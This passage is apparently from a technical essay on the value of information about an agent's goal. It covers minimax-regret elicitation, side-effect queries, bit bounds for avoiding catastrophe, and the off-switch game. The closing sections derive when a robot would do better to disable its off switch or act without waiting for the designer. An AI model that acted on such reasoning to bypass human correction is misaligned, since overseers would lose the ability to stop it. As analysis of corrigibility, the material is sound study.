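| Short path one time in five, at random | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the robot has to pick one path, it picks the long one. It can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it takes the short path with probability q, its expected regret is 4(1 − q) when the rug does not matter and 16q when it does. Both equal 3.2 at q = 0.2. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in treatment decisions. If the treatment might help or harm, the minimax-regret rule randomises. If randomising is ruled out, the rule is to treat only when the largest possible benefit exceeds the largest possible harm.

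A truthful answer about the rug removes all the regret, so its worst-case value is 4 points, or 3.2 if the robot can randomize between paths. If an answer rules out only some of the objectives, its worst-case value is the current minimax regret minus the highest minimax regret that any reply could leave. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that adding possibilities can't reduce minimax regret. Removing them therefore can't increase it, so the worst-case value of a truthful answer is never negative.

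The figure of 3.2 is also the value of full information at p = 0.8, the prior that makes information most valuable to the robot. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two figures always agree when there are finitely many objectives and policies and the agent can mix its policies. A robot without a prior can therefore be sure that learning the objective is worth at most 3.2 points on average, whichever prior is right, and it should not ask if asking would lose it more than that.

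### Eliciting rewards by regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret to agents that make many decisions in sequence. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent knows these probabilities but not the reward for each action in each state, so it works with a set of feasible reward functions. The designer's initial estimates, her answers to questions or her observed behaviour may limit this set.

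As in Turner's proof, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. If r lists the rewards and f lists the policy's discounted frequency of collecting each one, the value is r·f. The minimax regret of the feasible set is then

min over f of max over r of [ max over g of r·g − r·f ]

Here g is the best policy for r. We can think of this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the feasible reward function that makes that policy look worst. If the result is δ, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than δ under any feasible reward function.

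To compute this, Regan and Boutilier look for the smallest δ such that r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every feasible r and every policy g. There are infinitely many of these constraints, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the best f for them. It then searches for the reward function and policy that violate the bound most, adds the corresponding constraint and repeats. When no violations remain, the solution is exact.

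Searching for violations is the slow part because it requires a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Letting these variables take fractional values is much faster, and in random problems the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. The problem can become even harder if the agent can't randomise. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding a single minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the policy must be deterministic and memoryless and the candidate problems may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

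Regan and Boutilier's agent asks bound queries, such as whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least b. The designer only has to reply yes or no, and the agent can rephrase the question as a choice between an outcome and a gamble. The agent always sets b halfway between the current bounds, so either reply halves the range. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest range. The second, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's would collect that reward and picks the largest product, so the agent never asks about a reward that neither policy collects.

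They tested both strategies on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current solution strategy, minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the agent needed the rest to prove it.

By the end, the current solution strategy had left 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards, measured by the total width of their ranges. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. The strategy that always asked about the widest range left only 15.6 per cent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. Its questions provided more information about the designer's objective but less about what to do.

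The rug example shows how regret can vanish so early. Suppose again that driving over the rug does between 0 and 20 points of harm, so the short path is worth 10 minus the harm. If the designer says the harm is more than 4, the long path is certainly best and regret is zero, although the harm could still be anywhere from 4 to 20. Asking whether the harm is more than 10, the midpoint, is less useful in the worst case. If the designer says no, a robot that has to pick one path still has a minimax regret of 4, so the question's worst-case value is zero. Asking about 4, where the two paths tie, is worth 4 points.

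Regan and Boutilier also tried a computing problem in which an agent divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 900 pairs of states and actions, and calculating a server's gain from a given allocation takes a lot of computation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the pairs.

They compared their method with maximin, which picks the policy with the best guaranteed score. On the computing problem, questions chosen with the maximin policy covered 68 per cent of the pairs, and regret fell more slowly. Maximin can also give an agent no reason to ask. In the rug example, the long path guarantees 6 points. A truthful answer has no value under maximin because it doesn't raise that guarantee. The designer may reply that the rug matters, and then 6 is the most the robot can get.

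### When a few questions are enough

Lutz and colleagues study a different problem, but their results also suggest how much one question can do. Their agent prepares a small number of policies in advance, learns which candidate problem is the real one, and then uses the best policy it has prepared. A yes-or-no question can lead to at most two policies, so the best pair of prepared policies shows how far one such question could reduce regret. Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy always reduced regret more than adding any later one, often bringing it close to zero. This is encouraging for agents that can ask only once, though the right question has to exist and the designer has to be able to answer it.

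Zero regret applies only to the options the agent had when it asked. Suppose the robot knows the harm is more than 4, and then someone moves a table into the long path, lowering its value to 2. If the harm is just over 4, the short path is worth almost 6, so the long path's maximum regret is back to 4.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, avoid ordinary minimax regret for this reason. They wanted to estimate how people weigh six outcomes of a heart transplant system, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. The available policies change with the supply of donors and with clinical practice, and a regret bound for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. They therefore asked each person for comparisons until they had estimated that person's weights to a fixed accuracy. This took about 40 comparisons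 on average for 26 participants. They also note that minimax regret does not limit the number of questions in advance.

### Asking about side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that knows its task but not which side effects the designer will accept. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some also require it to move a box that might contain something fragile.

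The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. It treats the uncertain features as forbidden until the designer gives permission. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent can predict the effects of its actions and already has at least one safe policy. They also assume that the designer answers correctly, and that permission to change one feature isn't evidence about the others.

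The robot doesn't need to ask about irrelevant features. To find the relevant ones, it first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes which ones it would change. It then forbids changes to some of these, plans again and notes any new ones, repeating this until it has tried forbidding every combination of the noted features. A feature that none of these plans changes is irrelevant. In the example, the carpet, one door and two boxes are relevant, while another door and a third box are not.

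The agent may then ask one question about at most k of the relevant features. Zhang and colleagues measure a question's regret against the best other question of the same size, not against the best policy. An imaginary adversary chooses which features the designer would allow the agent to change, so that the question compares as badly as possible with an alternative. The agent picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

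Suppose our robot may ask about only one thing. The long path is safe and worth 6. Crossing the rug is worth 10 if the designer allows it, and a third route, which requires moving a box, is worth 9 if she allows that. If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that she would have allowed only moving the box, and the regret is 9 − 6 = 3. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that she would have allowed only crossing the rug, and the regret is 10 − 6 = 4. The robot therefore asks about the rug, because that gives the smaller worst-case regret.

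Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, each a separate unknown feature. Their algorithm always found a question with the lowest maximum regret, and it took much less time than checking every question. A greedy heuristic often did equally well when the agent could ask about only a few features, and even random questions did well when it could ask about almost all the relevant ones. The algorithm's advantage over the heuristic was largest when the agent could ask about four features and all ten were relevant.

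They also measured expected regret when the designer allowed each change with a fixed probability. Their method beat the greedy heuristic unless that probability was close to 0 or 1. This only modestly supports minimax regret, because they didn't compare their method with one that used the probabilities to choose its question.

The rule that unknown features are forbidden is much stricter than minimax regret. Suppose the designer would lose at most half a point if the robot drove over the rug. The short path would then be worth at least 9.5, and a robot that minimised maximum regret would take it without asking. Zhang and colleagues' robot would still go round the rug unless it had permission. This strictness means that a badly chosen question can make the answer less useful but can't make the robot unsafe.

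The method needs a safe policy to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this requirement but reintroduces probabilities to do so. Its robot tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. In one example, two routes share an unknown feature, which is acceptable to change with probability 0.5. Each route also has an unknown feature of its own, acceptable to change with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with one of the others takes 2.24. The worst case is three questions either way, so a robot that considered only the worst case would have no reason to ask about the shared feature first.

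### Worst cases and averages

Minimax regret gives every objective on the list full weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose the robot might also be carrying medical supplies that someone needs at once, which would make the short path worth 100 and the long path 6. The long path's maximum regret is now 94 and the short path's is still 16, so the robot takes the short path over the rug. Her answer is now worth 16 points in the worst case. If we instead give this possibility a probability of 0.001 and keep the other two in their original proportions, the robot still takes the long path, and full information is worth about 2.5 points instead of 2.4.

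Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the robot could cross the rug at a speed that would destroy it, for 30 points if the rug does not matter and −50 if it does. The maximum regret rises to 24 for the long path and 20 for the short path, and is 56 for the new option. The robot now prefers the short path to the long one because of an option it doesn't use. With the original prior, the new option has an expected value of −2, so the robot still takes the long path.

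So the choice of list influences the decision much as a prior would. Much of the economic theory of policy choice has used minimax methods since a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) notes that, under these methods, the decision maker starts with only the restrictions that define the feasible set. A broad list can lead to choices based on far-fetched cases, and a narrow one may leave out the true objective, in which case the guarantee fails. Minimax regret also does not solve the scale problem, since multiplying the "rug does not matter" column by ten raises the long path's regret to 40 and makes the robot take the short path.

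Wrong answers are also a problem. Regan and Boutilier's agent treats every reply as exact, so one mistake can permanently remove the true reward function from the feasible set. They leave noisy replies to future work. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more questions after estimating that person's weights, and the weights exactly predicted only 76 per cent of the replies. Some of the misses may come from Zilberstein and colleagues' assumption that utility is a weighted sum, but treating every such reply as a hard constraint would still be risky.

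If the error rate is known, the robot can average over the possible replies and take the worst case only over objectives. Suppose the designer's reply about the rug is right with probability 0.8 and the robot acts on it. Its expected regret is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the rug does not matter and 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 if it does. The maximum is 3.2, which the robot could also achieve without asking, by choosing randomly between the paths with suitable probabilities. If it takes the short path only 62.5 per cent of the time when she says she doesn't mind, and otherwise takes the long path, the maximum falls to 2.

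The best argument for minimax regret is that its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. A designer who has confirmed the bounds on her rewards can check the guarantee herself, whereas a value calculated from a prior is only as good as the prior. A robot that wrongly gave the harmless case a probability of 0.95 would take the short path and underestimate the value of asking, while one that minimised maximum regret would take the long path and value a truthful answer at 4. Ignoring probabilities also stops an agent from neglecting rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to training, where an adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the agent the highest expected regret, so levels that reveal a wrong goal can't be overlooked just because they are rare.

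Minimax regret is not always the cautious choice when the stakes are high. It counts a missed gain of 94 points as worse than damage that loses 16, which is why the robot crossed the rug when there might have been medical supplies. A designer who wants to rule out a certain kind of damage should forbid the robot to cause it without her permission, as Zhang and colleagues do in their 2018 paper. Minimax regret fits best when the set of objectives is narrow and well supported and the answers are reliable. If the set is broad or the answers are unreliable, using rough probabilities seems better than using none.

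The probabilities don't need to be precise. Suppose the designer can say only that the probability that the rug doesn't matter is between 0.5 and 0.7. The long path is best throughout that range, and full information is worth between 2 and 2.8 points. If asking takes one point's worth of time, the robot should ask.

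## How many bits about the goal an agent needs

A designer who can't stay to answer questions has to decide in advance how much to tell her agent. She can measure the information in her message in bits. Given a prior over objectives, we can work out how much a certain number of bits could be worth to the agent, and how many bits it needs to reach a target score.

### Mutual information and Stratonovich's measure

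The robot's uncertainty about the true objective R is its entropy, H(R) = −Σ P(R) · log₂ P(R). With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the rug, this is 0.97 bits. The mutual information between the objective and a message M is the information gain from receiving the message:

I(R; M) = H(R) − Σ P(m) · H(R | m)

Here m runs over the messages the robot might receive. As before, a truthful reply about the rug carries 0.97 bits and is worth 2.4 points, while a reply that is right 80 per cent of the time carries 0.27 bits and is worth 0.64. But another message with 0.27 bits might be worth more.

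The Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich dealt with this in 1965 by defining the value of an amount of information as the best that anyone could do with it. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) and *The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (2023) both use his definition, which in the notation used here is

U(λ) = max over P(π | R) of E[ V(π, R) ], subject to I(R; π) ≤ λ

The maximum is over every way the robot's policy π could depend on the true objective while carrying at most λ bits about it. This covers every message with λ bits, because a policy can't carry more information about the objective than the message that led to it. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) instead uses the reduction in expected loss, which is zero at zero bits. For the robot, this reduction is the maximum minus the 6 points it can get without a message.

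The table compares replies that are equally reliable under both objectives with the best message that carries the same information.

| Information in bits | Value of the equally reliable reply | Most that any message could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.51 | 1.52 | 1.82 |
| 0.97 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The best 0.27-bit message recommends the short path about 53 per cent of the time when the rug does not matter, but only 1.5 per cent when it does. A robot that follows it makes many needless detours but rarely damages a rug the designer cares about.

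Stratonovich also defined two stricter versions. In one, the action must be a fixed function of the true objective, with an entropy of at most λ. In the other, the logarithm of the number of different actions must be at most λ. With only two objectives, a fixed function reveals either everything or nothing about which one is true. So 0.27 bits are worth nothing to the robot by either measure, and the gain of 1.18 depends on messages that are sometimes wrong.

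### A proxy built from a message

We can also read the table from right to left. To gain 1.2 points, half the value of full information, the robot needs at least 0.27 bits. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues similarly ask how much the designer must tell a very capable agent to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer sends a message about her true reward function r*. The agent uses only this message to build a proxy reward r̂, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An outcome is a whole course of events, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call such an objective consequentialist because it scores only the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

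If the message is always k bits long, k must be at least I(r*; r̂), the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Letting the length vary lowers the minimum average length only slightly, by about 23 bits when the mutual information is 2.3 million bits. The message might be a set of choices between pairs of outcomes, which developers often use to train a reward model. Each choice carries at most one bit, so a proxy with a million bits of information about the true reward needs at least a million choices.

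Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected score of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value is the best expected score of an agent that knows its environment but maximises a reward function containing no information about the designer's preferences or the environment. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be much higher. They call a score catastrophic if it is below a threshold V†, set between the two values.

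### The number of bits required

Their first theorem gives the minimum information for an agent of this kind to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ ε) / p

The uninformed level ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities:

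D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed level is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then D = 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.33 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

We divide by the attainability because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the agent may have to go about a million places down its ranking before it finds one it can bring about, so it needs a proxy that puts good outcomes in roughly the top million places. With an uninformed ranking, the outcomes in those places would have an average true reward of at most 0.01, and raising the average to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits per place. The bits for each place add up because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different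 outcomes are independent, so information about one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's.

| Uninformed level | Attainability | Minimum information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion |
| One in a trillion | One in a million | 19 million |

At one bit per comparison, the designer would have to make 2.3 million comparisons to supply 2.3 million bits, which seems impractical. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, far less than the text developers use to train a language model. That text also describes the environment. The theorem's model leaves this out, because it assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through the true reward. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so 2.3 million bits may not be enough.

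Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, which can be much easier than describing one in full. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if the uninformed level is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is possible if nearly every conceivable record is worthless noise, but that good outcomes are so rare is a strong assumption, and it doesn't follow from the length of the records.

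### Outcomes that resemble one another

The least realistic assumption of the first theorem is that rewards are independent. If a designer dislikes one course of events in which her rug gets dirty, she probably dislikes others like it. The second theorem allows for this by dividing the outcomes into known groups, called cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

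Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes into cells helps little. They consider a deterministic environment and assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so an agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them. The cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the designer still has to send 2.3 million bits.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. Then there is about a 63 per cent chance that the agent can bring about at least one of them, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. "My tea is on the table and the rug is clean" describes a vast number of outcomes, and a household robot could bring about at least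 one of them in almost any house. If designers mostly care about such broad descriptions, the required message may be short.

Other kinds of structure reduce the number of bits even more. If the true reward is a weighted sum of 50 known features, specifying each weight with 10 bits takes 500 bits in all and fixes the reward of every outcome to that precision, however many outcomes there are. Marklund and colleagues would reply that human preferences are too complex for such a formula. That may be right, but then their conclusion depends largely on the complexity of preferences, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. They acknowledge that both theorems are limited in this respect and leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

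### Less capable agents

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the agent's competence at maximizing its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes also concerns an agent that pushes its proxy as high as it can. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem shows that a weaker agent can benefit from even a tiny amount of information about the goal.

This agent starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. It then chooses a new distribution over policies to maximise λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting distribution. A small λ keeps the new distribution close to the starting one. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information about the goal, combined with some λ above zero, gives the designer more than the contemporary value. This requires only that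 there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others.

To prove this, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the agent moves slightly towards the policies that the proxy favours. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so on average it neither helps nor hurts, while the scaled-down copy moves the agent towards policies that earn more true reward.

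Even a little information about the goal can raise an agent's expected score. Suppose a robot can only choose between two routes around the rug, one worth 7 and the other worth 5. It doesn't know which is which, so its expected score is 6. A hint that is right 55 per cent of the time carries 0.007 bits and raises the expected score to 6.1. A wrong hint can't do much damage because neither route crosses the rug.

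The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain will be. Developers already use rough equivalents when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such systems usually run with fixed parameters after training, and so don't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective when people use them. Whether they behave as if they did is an open question. Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues are interested in agents that keep learning what the designer wants.

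### Agents that treat the message as evidence

The first theorem still applies to an agent that treats the designer's message as evidence about her true objective, if the agent learns nothing more about that objective. Such an agent acts on the average reward given the message, which is a fixed proxy, so it still needs 2.3 million bits in the example. The proof itself replaces every proxy with the expected true reward given that proxy, and shows that the replacement never does worse.

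The designer needs to supply far fewer bits if she can answer questions once the agent has learned about its environment, because she no longer has to plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. (For this case, a sharper version of the theorem in the paper's appendix sets the uninformed level at 0.01, the average reward.) A fixed proxy again needs at least 2.3 million bits to reach 0.5. But an agent that already knows which outcomes are attainable could show the designer 128 of them, and she could reply with the number of a good one, which takes seven bits. The list has a 72 per cent chance of containing at least one good outcome, so the expected reward is 0.72.

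The designer's message is only seven bits long, but it may still be hard to provide. She has to recognise a good outcome when the agent shows her one, which is unrealistic if each outcome is a terabyte of logs. Before it asks her, the agent also has to learn about its environment without doing any damage.

The environment can also be evidence about what the designer wants. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the contemporary value can be high only if the true reward is related to what particular policies lead to. Standing aside, for example, tends to lead to outcomes that people like. The proxy agent uses its knowledge of the environment to plan, but never to revise its view of what is good. An agent with the right prior that also used that knowledge to revise its view would know that standing aside is a fairly good option, and would choose something else only if it expected better. It would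 therefore score at least the contemporary value on average, and so stay above the threshold, even if the designer sent no message.

So the theorem applies to an agent whose idea of the goal is fixed before it learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the agent could learn about the designer's preferences from her feedback as it acts, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from the environment itself. They don't work out when this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

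### What the present state of the world reveals

The spotless rug is an example of the last of these sources, which Rohin Shah and colleagues studied in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund and colleagues, draws on that work and adds that people will probably go on improving their surroundings if nobody deploys an agent. It also repeats a point from Shah and colleagues that the world can contain what people want without anyone having arranged it. For example, the air contains the oxygen people want because humans evolved on Earth, not because anyone chose the air's composition.

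The rug example illustrates how much such evidence might be worth. Suppose a rug the designer cares about is clean with probability 0.9, and one she doesn't care about is clean with probability 0.3. If the robot finds a clean rug, its probability that the rug doesn't matter falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and it takes the long path. If it finds a dirty one, the probability rises to 0.91, and it takes the short path. Looking at the rug gives the robot 0.28 bits of information and is worth 1.04 points. The designer's 80 per cent reliable reply gave almost as much information but was worth only 0.64 points, because it would more often send the robot over a rug she cared about.

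The evidence can be much stronger when there are many possibilities. Suppose a room could be arranged in 100 ways, only one of which suits the designer, and a robot without evidence would consider them equally likely. If the robot believes with probability 0.9 that people have already put the room in the arrangement they want, seeing the room gives it about 5.5 of the 6.6 bits it lacks.

Inferring goals from the state of the world requires a good model of how people shape their surroundings. A shabby rug may mean that the designer doesn't care about it, or that she can't afford a new one. The state of the world is also a poor guide to changes that people want but haven't yet been able to make, and those changes may be the reason for deploying an agent.

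### Whose bits these are

Mutual information, like the value of an answer, depends on the prior. The robot that wrongly assigned a probability of 0.95 to the rug not mattering would expect a truthful answer to carry only 0.29 bits instead of 0.97.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al.) treats the prior as the designer's uncertainty. If the prior belonged to the agent, it would be part of the design under evaluation, and a badly chosen prior could make a dangerous agent look safe. The designer may be uncertain about the environment partly because she doesn't know the facts, but her uncertainty about her own reward function is entirely specification uncertainty. She therefore has to work out the bits about her goal that she sends to the agent, and an agent that can get some of them from its surroundings saves her effort.

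### Averting harm and adding benefit

An agent can have high regret and still leave the designer better off. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare an agent's score with the baseline value, which is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that scores below the baseline does harm. A robot that knocks over a vase may score below it without causing a catastrophe, so they need another value to set a scale for how severe the harm is.

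They call this the orthogonal value. It is the expected score of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and follows the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that takes the shortest computer program to describe. A score V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · orthogonal value + (1 − η) · baseline value

In one example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, where the designer has a favourite square and a least favourite one. Past human activity has brought the state close to her favourite square, and people keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from expected improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less has lost at least half of the value people could otherwise expect.

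A second example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy everything she has built, but it almost certainly wouldn't produce the world she would hate most, perhaps a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the value a malicious agent could bring about. Marklund and colleagues originally used a value based on a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal, including in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They dropped it because it depended on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would do.

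Comparing the robot with a baseline shows whether it does harm, which the value of full information does not measure. Suppose that the designer gets 0 if she doesn't use the robot. If the probability that the rug does not matter is 0.6, the uninformed robot takes the long path and gives her 6 points whether or not she cares about the rug. Full information is worth 2.4 points, all of it extra benefit, because the robot never leaves her worse off than not using it.

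When the probability that the rug doesn't matter is 0.85, full information is again worth 2.4 points, but for a different reason. The uninformed robot now takes the short path, which leaves the designer 10 points below the baseline if the rug matters. Full information would raise her score in that case from −10 to 6. Of those 16 points, 10 are averted harm and 6 are added benefit. Multiplied by the 0.15 probability that the rug matters, the averted harm contributes 1.5 points and the added benefit 0.9.

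Marklund and colleagues' definition uses averages, and on average the uncertain robot is well above the baseline in both cases. More generally, an agent that has a sound prior and can stand aside at no loss to the designer never expects to leave her worse off than the baseline, however little she has told it, though it may still do so in a particular case. An agent that takes a wrong objective literally has no such protection. It needs the millions of bits in the first theorem to stay above a threshold no higher than the contemporary value, which a policy with no information can reach.

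## How the value of information affects deference to the designer

An agent can show the designer what it is about to do and let her stop it, instead of asking her what she wants. Her decision depends on what she wants, so it gives the agent information about the objective. An uncertain agent may therefore do better by leaving the choice to her, and its expected gain from deferring is a value of information.

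### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game in which the robot moves first. The robot can take its intended action at once, bypassing or disabling its off switch. It can instead announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, but the robot has only a prior over U. If the robot is switched off, by itself or by the human, the outcome is worth 0.

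Suppose something blocks the long path, so our robot can only drive over the rug or switch itself off. If the designer always decides correctly, she lets the robot cross when she doesn't mind and stops it when she does.

| | Rug does not matter (0.6) | Rug matters (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

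Deferring is worth 4 points more than crossing at once, which is the robot's best alternative. These 4 points are also the value of full information for a robot with these two options:

E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ) = 6 − 2 = 4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative. They point out that the same reasoning proves that information never has negative expected value. Even if the robot were 99 per cent sure that the rug didn't matter, it would expect 9.8 points from crossing at once and 9.9 from waiting.

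The robot expects to gain from waiting only if it believes the designer's decision is linked to U. If it believed the off switch shut it down at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 point, halfway between 2 and 0, so the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot that is certain the rug does not matter expects 10 points whether or not it waits, so even a small chance that the designer will stop it by mistake makes it prefer to cross at once.

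### When the designer makes mistakes

Suppose the designer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever objective is true. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the designer errs one time in ten (e = 0.1), waiting is worth 5. At e = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as crossing at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to cross without asking.

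For the general case, let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. The gain from deferring is

E[ π(U)·U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is positive when two conditions hold. First, the harm she is expected to prevent must exceed the benefit she is expected to block; otherwise, the robot should act at once. Second, the benefit she is expected to allow must exceed the harm she is expected to let through; otherwise, the robot should switch itself off. In the rug example, the first condition is 4(1 − e) > 6e, or e < 0.4, and the second is e < 0.6.

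The gain can be negative because a robot that defers has to abide by the designer's decision. If it only asked for her advice, it could ignore bad advice, so asking would never leave it worse off. But it would start to ignore her only once her error rate e exceeded 0.4, which is also when deferring leaves it worse off. At e = 0.4, a robot that is told to stop assigns a probability of 0.5 to the rug not mattering, so crossing is worth 0, the same as stopping. If she is any less reliable, it expects to do better by crossing.

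Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs more often when less is at stake, following the logistic response model, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring is then

σ² · E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The first term offsets this loss, and is larger when the robot is less sure of U and when the human's decisions follow U more closely. For example, suppose the robot's estimate of U has a mean of 2 and the noise level in the human's decisions is 1. The robot gains about 3 points by deferring if the standard deviation of its estimate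 is 10, but loses about 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1, because it is already nearly sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer who makes her robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, to encourage it to defer, can make it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that the rug doesn't matter, and the designer errs 20 per cent of the time. Crossing is worth 9 and deferring 7.5. A robot built to assign a probability of 0.6 instead would value these options at 2 and 4, so it would defer and lose 1.5 points. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The more actions a robot could choose from, the more value it lost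 when its designer strengthened its incentive to defer.

### Do five numbers settle the choice?

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that game theory assumes rational players, while the human in the original analysis makes mistakes. They replace the human with a rational player who has the human's true utility function with probability 1 − e and its exact opposite with probability e. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

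The two kinds of mistake can have different probabilities. If the designer wrongly stops a harmless crossing with probability e₁ and wrongly allows a harmful one with probability e₂, waiting is worth 6(1 − e₁) − 4e₂. The robot should wait if 6e₁ + 4e₂ is at most 4. If the designer never stops a harmless crossing, the robot therefore has no reason to act without waiting for her decision, however many harmful crossings she allows.

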